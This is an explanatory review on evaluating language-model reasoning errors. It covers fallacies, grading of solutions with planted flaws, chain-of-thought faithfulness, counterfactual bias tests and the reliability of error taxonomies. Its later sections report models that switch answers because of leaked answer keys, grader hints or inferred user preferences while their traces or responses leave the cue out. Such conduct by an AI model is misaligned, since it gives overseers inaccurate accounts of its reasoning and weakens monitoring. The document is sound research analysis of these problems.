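DINA copes well with occasional slips, but it uses only right and wrong marks, so it would give the pupil who writes 657 and the pupil who writes 653 the same diagnosis, that they can't borrow. It also assumes that, once we know someone's skills, their success on one question doesn't help predict their success on another. The pupils who always add 10 to the numerator violate this assumption, because they get every question about tenths right and the others wrong. If the table of skills doesn't distinguish tenths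 from other fractions, the model has to treat their right answers as lucky guesses.

*From Scores to Skills* (2025) applied cognitive diagnosis to 30 language models. The questions were based on an accountancy exam, and experts had labelled them with the skills required. The study found gaps in particular areas of financial knowledge that a single score would hide. A developer can use such a skill profile to decide what to test further, but not to identify which faulty rule a model follows. Thirty models is also a small sample for estimating slip and guess rates. If 20 models have a skill and the true slip rate on a question is 10%, the estimate from one attempt each has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

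### From human biases to error categories

Researchers studying language models have often started from errors that psychologists had already documented in people. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models 12 reasoning tasks, ten times each. One was the Linda problem, which describes a woman concerned with social justice. People often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

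The researchers classified each response as correct or incorrect, and as human-like or not. An incorrect response was human-like if it showed the bias that the task was designed to reveal. A correct response was human-like if its reasoning was also correct. Calling correct reasoning human-like is odd, since psychologists chose most of these tasks because people reason badly on them. GPT-4 had the highest share of human-like responses, 73.3%, but nearly all of those were correct answers with correct reasoning.

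The table gives the counts for five of the models, calculated from the published proportions. Each model gave 120 responses, including a few without an answer.

| Model | Right answers | Right, but with faulty reasoning | Wrong answers | Wrong in the human way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 14 | 23 | 5 |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 12 | 41 | 15 |
| Bard | 71 | 28 | 49 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 5 | 79 | 26 |
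| Llama 2 7B | 26 | 23 | 93 | 20 |

Most wrong answers did not show the expected bias, so a list of human biases would have been a poor guide to how these models fail. The share of wrong answers that showed the bias ranged from about 20% for Bard to 37% for Claude 2, with no clear relation to accuracy. Of Llama 2 7B's 26 right answers, 23 had faulty reasoning.

The study was small, and most of its 12 tasks are famous, so they may have been in the models' training data. The same model often gave different answers to the same task. Readers also had to judge the reasoning, so the categories depend on how well readers agree.

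### Fallacies that a theory predicts

A theory that predicts errors in advance lets researchers generate new problems instead of reusing famous ones. The erotetic theory of reasoning, named after the Greek word for a question, does this for human fallacies. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, illustrate it with a hand of cards:

- The hand contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack.
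- The hand contains an ace.

Most people conclude that there is a queen. That doesn't follow, because a hand with an ace, a king and a jack but no queen fits both statements. According to the theory, people treat the first statement as a question about whether the hand has an ace and a queen or a king and a jack. They then take "an ace" as the answer, discard the king-and-jack possibility too early, and conclude that there is a queen.

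The theory holds that the same process also produces good inferences, such as the valid conclusion that there is a king from "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace". So a model that learned to imitate ordinary human reasoning, even mostly from good examples, might also pick up the fallacies. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested three OpenAI models on 61 problems. The share of problems on which a model produced a predicted fallacy rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4. When the researchers instead asked whether the fallacious conclusion followed, the figures were 18%, 23% and 20%, so the rise appeared mainly when models had to supply the conclusion themselves.

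Richardson, Kearns and colleagues extended the test to 38 models in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026. They used a program that implements the theory to generate 400 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, and kept 383 after checks. They phrased the problems in 12 invented settings, such as an alchemist's study of "cosmic dust", to limit content effects and make it unlikely that models had seen the problems before. Each prompt asked what, if anything, followed. GPT-4.1-mini translated the answers into logical notation, and software checked whether each one followed from the premises and whether the theory predicted it.

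The main measure was

fallacy share = wrong answers that the theory predicts / all wrong answers.

Richardson and colleagues measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. More capable models tended to have a higher fallacy share (rank correlation ρ = 0.360, p = 0.0265). Capability did not correlate significantly with the share of correct answers (ρ = −0.04), which averaged 40.6% and ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%.

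### What a correlation of 0.36 supports

A rank correlation of 0.360 is modest. Its square is 0.13, so a model's capability ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in its fallacy-share ranking. If the data roughly follow bell curves, the more capable of two randomly chosen models would have the higher fallacy share about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The correlation is evidence of a tendency across this group of models, but it is too weak to predict any one model's fallacy share.

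With 38 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.62. Even this interval assumes the models are independent, but many are versions of the same system or come from the same developer. Richardson and colleagues also found correlations with training compute (19 models) and with scores on another benchmark (nine models). These correlations are useful checks on the measure of capability, but they reuse some of the same models, so they aren't independent confirmation.

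As with error-incoherence, the share of errors that are fallacies can rise without the number of fallacies rising. Richardson and colleagues found no significant correlation between capability and the proportion of all answers that were fallacies. The study is therefore evidence about the mix of errors and doesn't establish that better models commit more human fallacies.

The lack of a correlation with correctness needs similar caution. The confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.36 to 0.29, so a modest relationship in either direction is possible. Any answer that followed from the premises counted as correct, so a model could be marked correct for repeating one of them, while a model that tried to draw an informative conclusion took a greater risk of being marked wrong. And because every problem was designed to invite a fallacy, the result is weak evidence about logical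 ability in general.

Richardson and colleagues suggest, without claiming to know the cause, that stronger models may have trained on more fallacious human reasoning, or that later training on human feedback may make models reason more alike. It is unclear whether the tendency holds for current models, because all 38 models in the study are now old and the reasoning models had only 2,400 tokens for thinking.

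### Reversing the premises

The order of the premises doesn't change what follows from them, but the erotetic theory predicts that it affects people's reasoning, because "there is an ace" can't serve as the answer to a question nobody has raised yet. Earlier experiments had found that people commit the card fallacy less often when they hear about the ace first.

When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies became correct answers, as did 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 20% of Gemma 3 27B's. They reported that the effect was statistically significant at the 5% level for 27 of the 38 models.

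These figures don't include a comparison in which the researchers asked the same question again in the original order. Some fallacies would probably have disappeared then too, as many of Claude Sonnet 4's errors did on the Novel Operator Test. The reported test statistics also match a calculation that subtracts the fallacies that disappeared after the reversal but doesn't add those that appeared only after it. For GPT-4.5, for example, they fit a comparison of 25 fallacies before the reversal with the eight left after 17 disappeared. An order effect like the one in people is plausible, but measuring it would require repeating the original order and counting changes in both directions.

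### Several rules can fit the same answers

More than one rule will fit an evaluator's data, however many answers the evaluator collects. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit both rules. The rules differ on 68 + 57, where addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke was asking what makes it true that a person means addition, but his example also illustrates the evaluator's practical problem. Asking for 68 + 57 would distinguish addition from quus, but not from a similar rule that differs from addition only for numbers above a million.

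Evaluators can still narrow the choice among rules they consider plausible. Tatsuoka and colleagues did this for the addition of positive and negative numbers. They listed three ways of getting the size of the answer and six ways of choosing its sign, which makes 18 possible rules. Suppose a pupil answers −5 + 6 with 11, and 7 + −9 with 16. Both answers come from adding the sizes, which leaves six rules:

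| How the pupil chooses the sign | −5 + 6 | 7 + −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the larger number | 11 | −16 |
| Sign of the smaller number | −11 | 16 |
| Always plus | 11 | 16 |
| Always minus | −11 | −16 |
| Sign of the first number | −11 | 16 |
| Sign of the second number | 11 | −16 |

The first answer fits three of them, and the second leaves only "always plus". If the second question had been −3 + 8, all three remaining rules would have predicted 11, so the answer would not have helped distinguish between them. Tatsuoka and colleagues built a test that chose each question to rule out more candidates. It needed at most four questions if the pupil kept to one rule, and made no diagnosis if the pupil switched rules between questions.

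This method can only find rules that are on the list. Tatsuoka and colleagues found that pupils who had learned with a number line made different errors from those who had learned verbal rules, so a list made for one group could miss the other group's errors. A list of human fallacies may likewise omit rules that language models follow, such as Claude's sorting of colours by their code numbers in the ConceptARC puzzles. An evaluator can check a diagnosis by using it to predict the exact wrong answers the model will give to new questions. If the predictions fail, the rule was wrong or the model doesn't follow it consistently.

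No choice of questions can solve a related problem, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, what an agent wants and how it turns its wants into actions. At least three explanations then fit any behaviour perfectly:

- The agent wants exactly what it does and pursues it rationally.
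- The agent wants the opposite and always picks the worst action for getting it.
- The agent acts as it does regardless of what it wants.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that explanations like these are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. The true explanation, which combines ordinary wants with a particular set of human failings, may well be more complicated.

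A pupil who writes 657 may want the right answer but have a faulty rule. Another may know how to borrow but want to fail, and work out what a pupil with the faulty rule would write. If both do this consistently, they will give the same answer to every question. An examiner can learn to predict those answers, but can't decide whether they are mistakes without an assumption about what the pupil wants or evidence other than the answers.

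## What reading the reasoning can and cannot reveal

A pupil's written working is the most obvious evidence besides the answers. If the page shows two struck-out sixes, the examiner can see the rule the pupil used instead of inferring it. Evaluators can read a model's reasoning trace in the same way, but the grader, often another model, may miss the flaw. The trace may also leave out whatever produced the answer.

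### Right answers with planted flaws

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models grade reasoning when the final answer doesn't reveal the flaws. The researchers took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and introduced errors into the reasoning, but kept the right answers. This produced 1,001 "Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning" (VAIR) solutions.

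They planted four kinds of flaw. Take a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. After the first stop, 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain, so the stops are 40 − 15 = 25 miles apart. The flaws would look like this:

- **Missing premises:** the question no longer mentions the 15 miles, but the solution uses the figure anyway.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** 40 − 15 = 25 comes first, and 60 − 20 = 40 comes after it.
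- **Missing reasoning:** after the first stop, 40 miles remain, so the stops are 25 miles apart.
- **Circular reasoning:** the distance must be 25 miles, because 25 is the value that the trip requires.

Graders gave each solution 0 to 3 points, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. The controls were 861 flawless solutions and 861 with both wrong reasoning and a wrong answer.

All nine models in the study could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the flawless solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers. They did much worse on the VAIR solutions, as the figures for five of them show.

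| Model | VAIR solutions marked down |
|---|---|
| GPT o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

The wrong-answer solutions might have been easy to spot because the model Gemini 3 Flash had written them in its own style. When Sun and colleagues had Gemini imitate the style of the original solutions, five of the models still caught 88.8% to 99.6% of the wrong-answer solutions.

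The researchers also gave 195 American adults three problems to solve and nine solutions to grade. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the VAIR flaws, a gap of about six points, compared with up to 73 points for the models. But the gap is a poor measure of grading skill, because solving fewer problems leaves less room for a gap. Claude Fable 5 has a larger gap than the participants but catches more flaws.

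People were also stricter in general. They marked down 17% of the flawless solutions, whereas no model marked down more than 9.5%. The sensitivity measure d′, which accounts for this difference, is 1.62 for people and between 1.35 and 1.87 for GPT 5 when telling flawless solutions from VAIR ones, even though GPT 5 caught far fewer flaws. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because they graded only school-level problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them.

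### Whether shuffled and missing steps are invalid

People did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step. Either they overlooked the gap, or they noticed it and didn't mind.

In strict logic, leaving out steps or reordering them doesn't make an argument invalid. If the question implies that 40 miles remain, and the question plus that fact implies that the stops are 25 miles apart, then the question alone implies the 25 miles. But by this standard a bare "25" would also pass, because the right answer to a solvable problem always follows from the question. A grader who wants a derivation must therefore also require steps small enough for a reader to see why each one follows, and how small that is depends on the reader. A missing premise, however, does make a solution invalid on any definition. Without the 15 miles, the question no longer implies the answer.

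Mathematicians often leave gaps in their proofs on purpose, according to *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (Andersen, 2020), a study based on interviews with them about refereeing. Some instructions for grading proofs allow for this. Those in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) count a gap as an error only if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader couldn't fill it by standard methods. Under these instructions, the bike solution with the missing subtraction would pass. The human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) also received instructions on which omissions were acceptable.

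Sun and colleagues' instructions were stricter, but clearer about some flaws than others. They listed "logical leaps" as a fault. In one of the six graded examples, a shuffled solution got 1 point out of 3, so a grader who gave such solutions full marks was ignoring the instructions. A missing step was more of a judgment call, because no example showed how to grade one by itself. One example left out the final subtraction and got 0 points, but the stated reason was that the student had made up the premises.

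Solutions with circular reasoning or a missing premise make up almost half of the dataset. A grader who accepted all of them and caught every other flaw would score 51.3%, about the same as GPT 5. GPT 5's errors may not have followed this pattern, but a score near 50% is compatible with a lenient standard and good attention, while GPT o1's 25.2% is not. Even if every flaw GPT o1 caught was one of these two, it must have missed about half of the solutions that had them.

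Sun and colleagues told three open models to reject any solution with a logical gap or leap, even if its answer was right. The table shows how often the models did so in each category.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |

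Missing premises are errors by any reasonable standard, and the models failed to catch 27% to 37% of them. So the models have a real weakness as graders, but the overall VAIR scores overstate it if small gaps and untidy order in the reasoning are acceptable.

### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to answer confirmation bias, in which a model that finds the right answer in a solution overlooks flaws in the steps or explains them away. They looked for evidence of this first in the models' reasoning traces, then in their activations, and finally tested it by changing the activations.

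Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the traces, or summaries of them where the developer doesn't release the full text. Many showed the grader solving the problem itself and then comparing answers. GPT-5.4, for instance, recalculated every value in a shuffled solution and gave it full marks, remarking only that the order was "not ideal". DeepSeek R1 noticed the missing subtraction in the bike solution but assumed the student had done it "internally".

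Haiku's labels matched human ones about three-quarters of the time. Haiku was also told that the solutions were flawed, which could make any approval look like a mistake. One supposedly circular solution concerned 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. Amid pompous wording, it stated that 20 is the only whole number that, when doubled for the cars, completes the 60. GPT 6 Astra accepted this as equivalent to t + 2t = 60. The study counts that as a forced rationalisation, but Astra's reading is fair.

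Next, the researchers trained probes on the activations of four open models. One probe learned to distinguish flawless solutions that GPT-oss-20B had accepted from flawed ones that it had rejected. It was right about 89% of the time on new examples of both kinds, but did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of validity. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to detect the model's verdict, which was correct on every training example. Such a probe would fail on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

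The same doubt applies to the probes used at successive points in the model's reasoning trace. When the model went on to accept a flawed solution, the probes' estimate of the probability that the solution was valid rose from about 50% to over 80%. But the model was also approaching a favourable verdict, which may explain the rise.

A probe trained on all three kinds of example classified 84% of the shuffled solutions as invalid, while GPT-oss-20B rejected only 23%. The activations therefore contained information about the disorder in many solutions that the model accepted. This is consistent with answer confirmation bias, but equally consistent with a grader that doesn't count disorder as an error.

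An intervention by Sun and colleagues provides better evidence. They took flawed solutions with right answers that a model had accepted, and added 1 to each answer, so that 9 became 10. They recorded the model's activations at the altered answer, then substituted them while the model read the original solution. The model then processed the right answer as a wrong one, although the text hadn't changed. Its verdict changed to "incorrect" in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Altering the text itself had a similar effect.

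So the answer influences the verdict. It is less clear whether a right answer stops the model from detecting the flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected whatever its reasoning. In one example, the model rejected the altered solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, not because the reasoning was empty. A more direct test would remove the final answer and count how often the model identifies the planted flaw.

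A grader that relies on the final answer to judge reasoning gives grades that largely repeat the accuracy score, so it does little to help an evaluator find bad reasoning behind right answers. Relying on the answer is sensible for ordinary homework, where right answers usually come from good reasoning.

### Process reward models

Process reward models should do better, because developers train them to score each step rather than only the result. Sun and colleagues tested three. With a solution counted as flawed if any step scored below 0.5, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. It flagged 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step. The other two models flagged fewer VAIR solutions overall.

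Part of the reason may be how developers label the training data. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so they often have a model complete the solution many times from a given step, then label the step with the share of attempts that reach the right answer. A wrong step that the model corrects in nine of ten attempts gets a label of 0.9. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes this problem and its opposite, in which a correct step gets a low label because the model makes a mistake later. Sun and colleagues suspect that missing and shuffled steps are especially easy for a strong model to repair. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, the training labels bias step scores toward solutions with right answers.

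Training data with more correct steps than wrong ones can also make a process reward model lenient, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). But not every process reward model is lenient. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B correctly labelled 90.8% of the correct steps and 42.9% of the wrong ones, while Skywork-PRM-7B correctly labelled 22.7% of the correct steps and 93.0% of the wrong ones. The first model leans heavily towards "correct" and the second towards "wrong", so an evaluator needs both figures to judge a process reward model.

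General judge models have trouble too. Those tested on detecting solution hacking often missed it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and automated grading of university-level proofs, describes current judge models as overly lenient.

### Faithfulness

Even a perfect grader of steps could be grading an argument that had little to do with the answer. A trace is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four criteria:

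- **Causal relevance:** the steps matter, so replacing one with its opposite would affect the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the written steps, which don't merely justify it afterwards.
- **Completeness:** the trace includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the standards of good reasoning.

Soundness is an odd requirement for a faithful explanation, and Barez and colleagues say it isn't a strict one, because a model can reason badly. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, and writes "I struck out the sixes", gives a faithful account of invalid reasoning. If the pupil instead writes "I divided both numbers by 16", the account is valid but unfaithful, and an examiner who grades only the written steps will give it full marks.

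In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 accurately explain how they reach their answers. They reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position on a new question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models justified the chosen option without mentioning the pattern.

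Those models are long obsolete. Today's reasoning models write much longer traces before they answer, and researchers have tested them with similar planted cues. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, the prompt contained a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion in about 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of several hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, and a judge model then checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Overall, the traces acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale,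 and it also varied with the type of hint.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

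Young's figure for how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one. This doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning models acknowledge hints more often than they did in 2025, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The classification method also affects the measured rate. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 switches and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

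Some of the switches may also be accidents, because adding any text to a prompt can change an answer. If the hint's content didn't cause the switch, there was no influence for the trace to mention. A sixth cue, which only moved the wrong option to position A, produced 186 switches. If 186 of the switches for each written hint were accidents, excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50% for the earlier conversation and from 79.4% to about 84% for the leaked key, which would reduce the difference between the hints but not eliminate it.

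By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their final responses. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its final responses. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, so outside evaluators of those models have to work with summaries and final responses.

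### Cues in emails and files

AI agents also pick up cues from the documents they retrieve. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models questions along with evidence of a user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative politics. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, and in each place it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

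The researchers looked at answers that matched the preference and checked whether the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference. They also recorded one less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a message, with a difference of 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably reduce this difference.

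Some of the matches may be coincidences. Each question came with two opposite preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match half of them. The models' answers matched 43% to 58% of the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position when given no cue. The result is still good evidence that a method tested on cues in the user's message may work less well for agents.

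### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can omit a hint and still describe much of what led to the answer. They tested small Llama and Gemma models and found that at least 80% of the traces behind hinted answers did not mention the hint. When they replaced those traces with three dots, the share of answers that changed was above 20% in many of the tests and reached as high as 60%. The written steps had therefore contributed to some of the answers.

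They also argue that many omissions result from limited space, because a hint missing from one trace often appears in another. With 16 attempts, Gemma had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶), so this figure doesn't show that Gemma mentioned it often. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.

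Zaman and Srivastava are right that an incomplete trace isn't necessarily false. But an evaluator trying to find a bias has the same problem with both, because the cause is missing from the trace.

Traces can also contain steps that have little or no effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal influence on the answers to mathematics questions. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that such steps tend to come late. The model's provisional answers varied up to a certain point, then almost always matched its final answer, and the remaining steps seemed to have no influence. An error after that point would lower the trace's grade without having affected the answer.

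### Changing the input

An evaluator can test for an unmentioned influence by changing only the suspected factor. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues did this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) for decisions on loans, job interviews and university admissions. In one test, they varied one sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion as a factor. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Someone who read only one of these arguments could find it reasonable.

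The published p-value implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. Random variation would produce about as many changes in each direction, so it could account for around 260 of the 350. In many of those cases, a trace that leaves out religion may be accurate. The test can show a bias across the applications as a whole, but not which individual decisions the bias caused.

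Counting every changed answer without regard to direction can mislead. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone is little evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing any targeted change with a harmless rewording of similar length. They also measure the direction of the effect where possible, and found a clear gender bias that way in another task, classifying people's occupations from their biographies.

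Judge models need the same test. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false dates to pairs of responses and found that GPT-4o's verdicts on creative writing shifted by 16 points towards whichever response was labelled 2025 rather than 1950.

To test whether believability affects a model's verdicts on syllogisms, an evaluator could keep an argument's form and replace a believable conclusion with an unbelievable one. As a control, the evaluator could reword the argument without changing its believability. If the verdicts repeatedly change with believability but not with the rewording, believability is influencing them, even if every reasoning trace contains a flawless derivation and never mentions believability.

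## Whether error categories are reliable enough to compare models

Changing a conclusion's believability tests one suspected influence at a time. To describe a model's errors more broadly, evaluators often define a taxonomy of failures and have a judge model assign each wrong answer to one category. They can then report, for example, that 40% of one model's errors and 60% of another's fall into a certain category. The comparison means little unless another labeller using the same definitions would get roughly the same figures.

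### What taxonomies sort by

Published taxonomies sort failures by the type of task, the kind of faulty step or the presumed cause. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the research and classifies failures in two ways. The first is by type of reasoning, which can be informal (everyday and social judgment), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (dealing with the physical world). The second is by type of failure. Fundamental failures stem from how models are built and appear across many tasks, application-specific limitations are confined to one domain, and robustness issues appear when a small change to a question changes the result.

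The grid's second side mixes causes with symptoms, so one failure can belong in two places. Song and colleagues describe cognitive biases as fundamental failures that also show up as robustness problems. This overlap is harmless in a survey meant to organise the literature, but it would be a problem for anyone who used the grid to count errors.

Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, sort answers by the faulty step instead. Right answers have either sound reasoning or "hollow convergence", which is incomplete or unverifiable reasoning. Wrong answers fall into four categories: accepting a false premise, skipping steps, carrying on after reaching the right result, and letting one early error spread through otherwise correct reasoning.

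A taxonomy has to meet three conditions before its percentages count as measurements:

- The boundaries between categories are clear enough to settle most cases.
- Different labellers put the same failures in the same categories.
- The percentages don't depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which the labeller considers the categories.

Theory-predicted fallacies largely avoid the second problem, because software computes which wrong answers count as fallacies. Most other taxonomies rely on labellers' judgment, so evaluators have to measure how well the labellers agree.

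### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, but they will agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating chance agreement from how often each labeller applies the category. It uses the same formula that Mancoridis and Hitzig used for self-consistency, in which 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

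In the made-up example below, two labellers decide whether each of 100 wrong answers belongs to a category.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both apply it | 46 | 1 |
| Only the first labeller applies it | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second labeller applies it | 4 | 4 |
| Neither applies it | 46 | 91 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.16 |

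Each labeller applies the rare category to five of the 100 answers. If they did so at random, both would apply it to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of answers and neither would apply it to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16. The labellers agree on 92 answers, but neither applied the category to 91 of those. At least one labeller applied it to the other nine answers, and both applied it to only one of them.

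*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) reports that three judge models agreed on most answers in one category because all three almost always labelled it "false", but their kappas were low. Kappa averaged 0.118 over all the categories. The paper cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement between people and notes that 0.80 is the minimum in many texts, though both cut-offs are conventions.

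### Compositional Collapse

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure "Compositional Collapse" across models and languages. In this kind of failure, a model identifies a required part of a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted translated school mathematics problems in eleven languages. After Beesetty excluded 60 records with technical faults, 2,316 remained, including 1,546 failures.

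One judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, received each question, the reference answer and the tested model's response. It marked the answer right or wrong and checked for evidence of three types of failure: Collapse; Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are right but a later one introduces an error that spreads; and Format Instability, which applied to only one set of problems. Failed responses with no evidence of any of these went into a leftover category.

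A response could show evidence of several failures, but Beesetty wanted one label for each. A program therefore tested the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. With Collapse tested first, it was the most common failure in all twelve models. The study's results for the different orders imply this breakdown:

| Evidence the judge found | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26.4% |
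| Drift only | 14.9% |
| More than one kind | 50.1% |
| None | 8.5% |

Nearly all the failures in the third row showed both Collapse and Drift. A model that starts correctly and later drops something it had noticed fits both definitions, so the failure's category depends on which test the program runs first. Collapse accounts for 76.4% of all failures if the program tests for it first and 26.4% if it tests for it last. Testing for Drift before Collapse was enough to make Drift the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models.

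The order also changes how the models compare. The last column below is approximate because it comes from subtracting each model's share of failures with more than one kind of evidence.

| Model | Collapse share, Collapse tested first | Collapse share, Drift tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-Chat-7b | 90.2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32b | 75.0% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.5% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | 11% |

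Claude Sonnet 5 has the second-lowest share of the twelve models under one order and the highest under the other. Few of its failures fitted more than one category, but it was also the judge. Beesetty can't tell whether its errors were really more distinct or whether it classified doubtful cases differently when judging its own work.

Including weak models inflates the overlap between error categories. Four of the twelve models solved fewer than 10% of the problems and produced almost half of the failures. Among the other eight, 38.7% of failures fitted more than one category, which is still enough to change which category is most common.

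### People agreed with each other but not with the judge

Native speakers of the eleven languages, one for each, then reviewed 179 of the responses. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the answers were right, with a kappa of 0.932. For the 142 responses they considered wrong, they also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it:

| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse |
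|---|---|---|
| **Judge: Collapse** | 38 | 56 |
| **Judge: not Collapse** | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142, or 50.7%. Chance alone would give 45.7%, so kappa is only 0.093.

A kappa this low could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that this judge applied it in its own way. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 responses. The second reviewers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the kappa between the two sets of reviewers was 0.659, while neither set's kappa with the judge exceeded 0.094.

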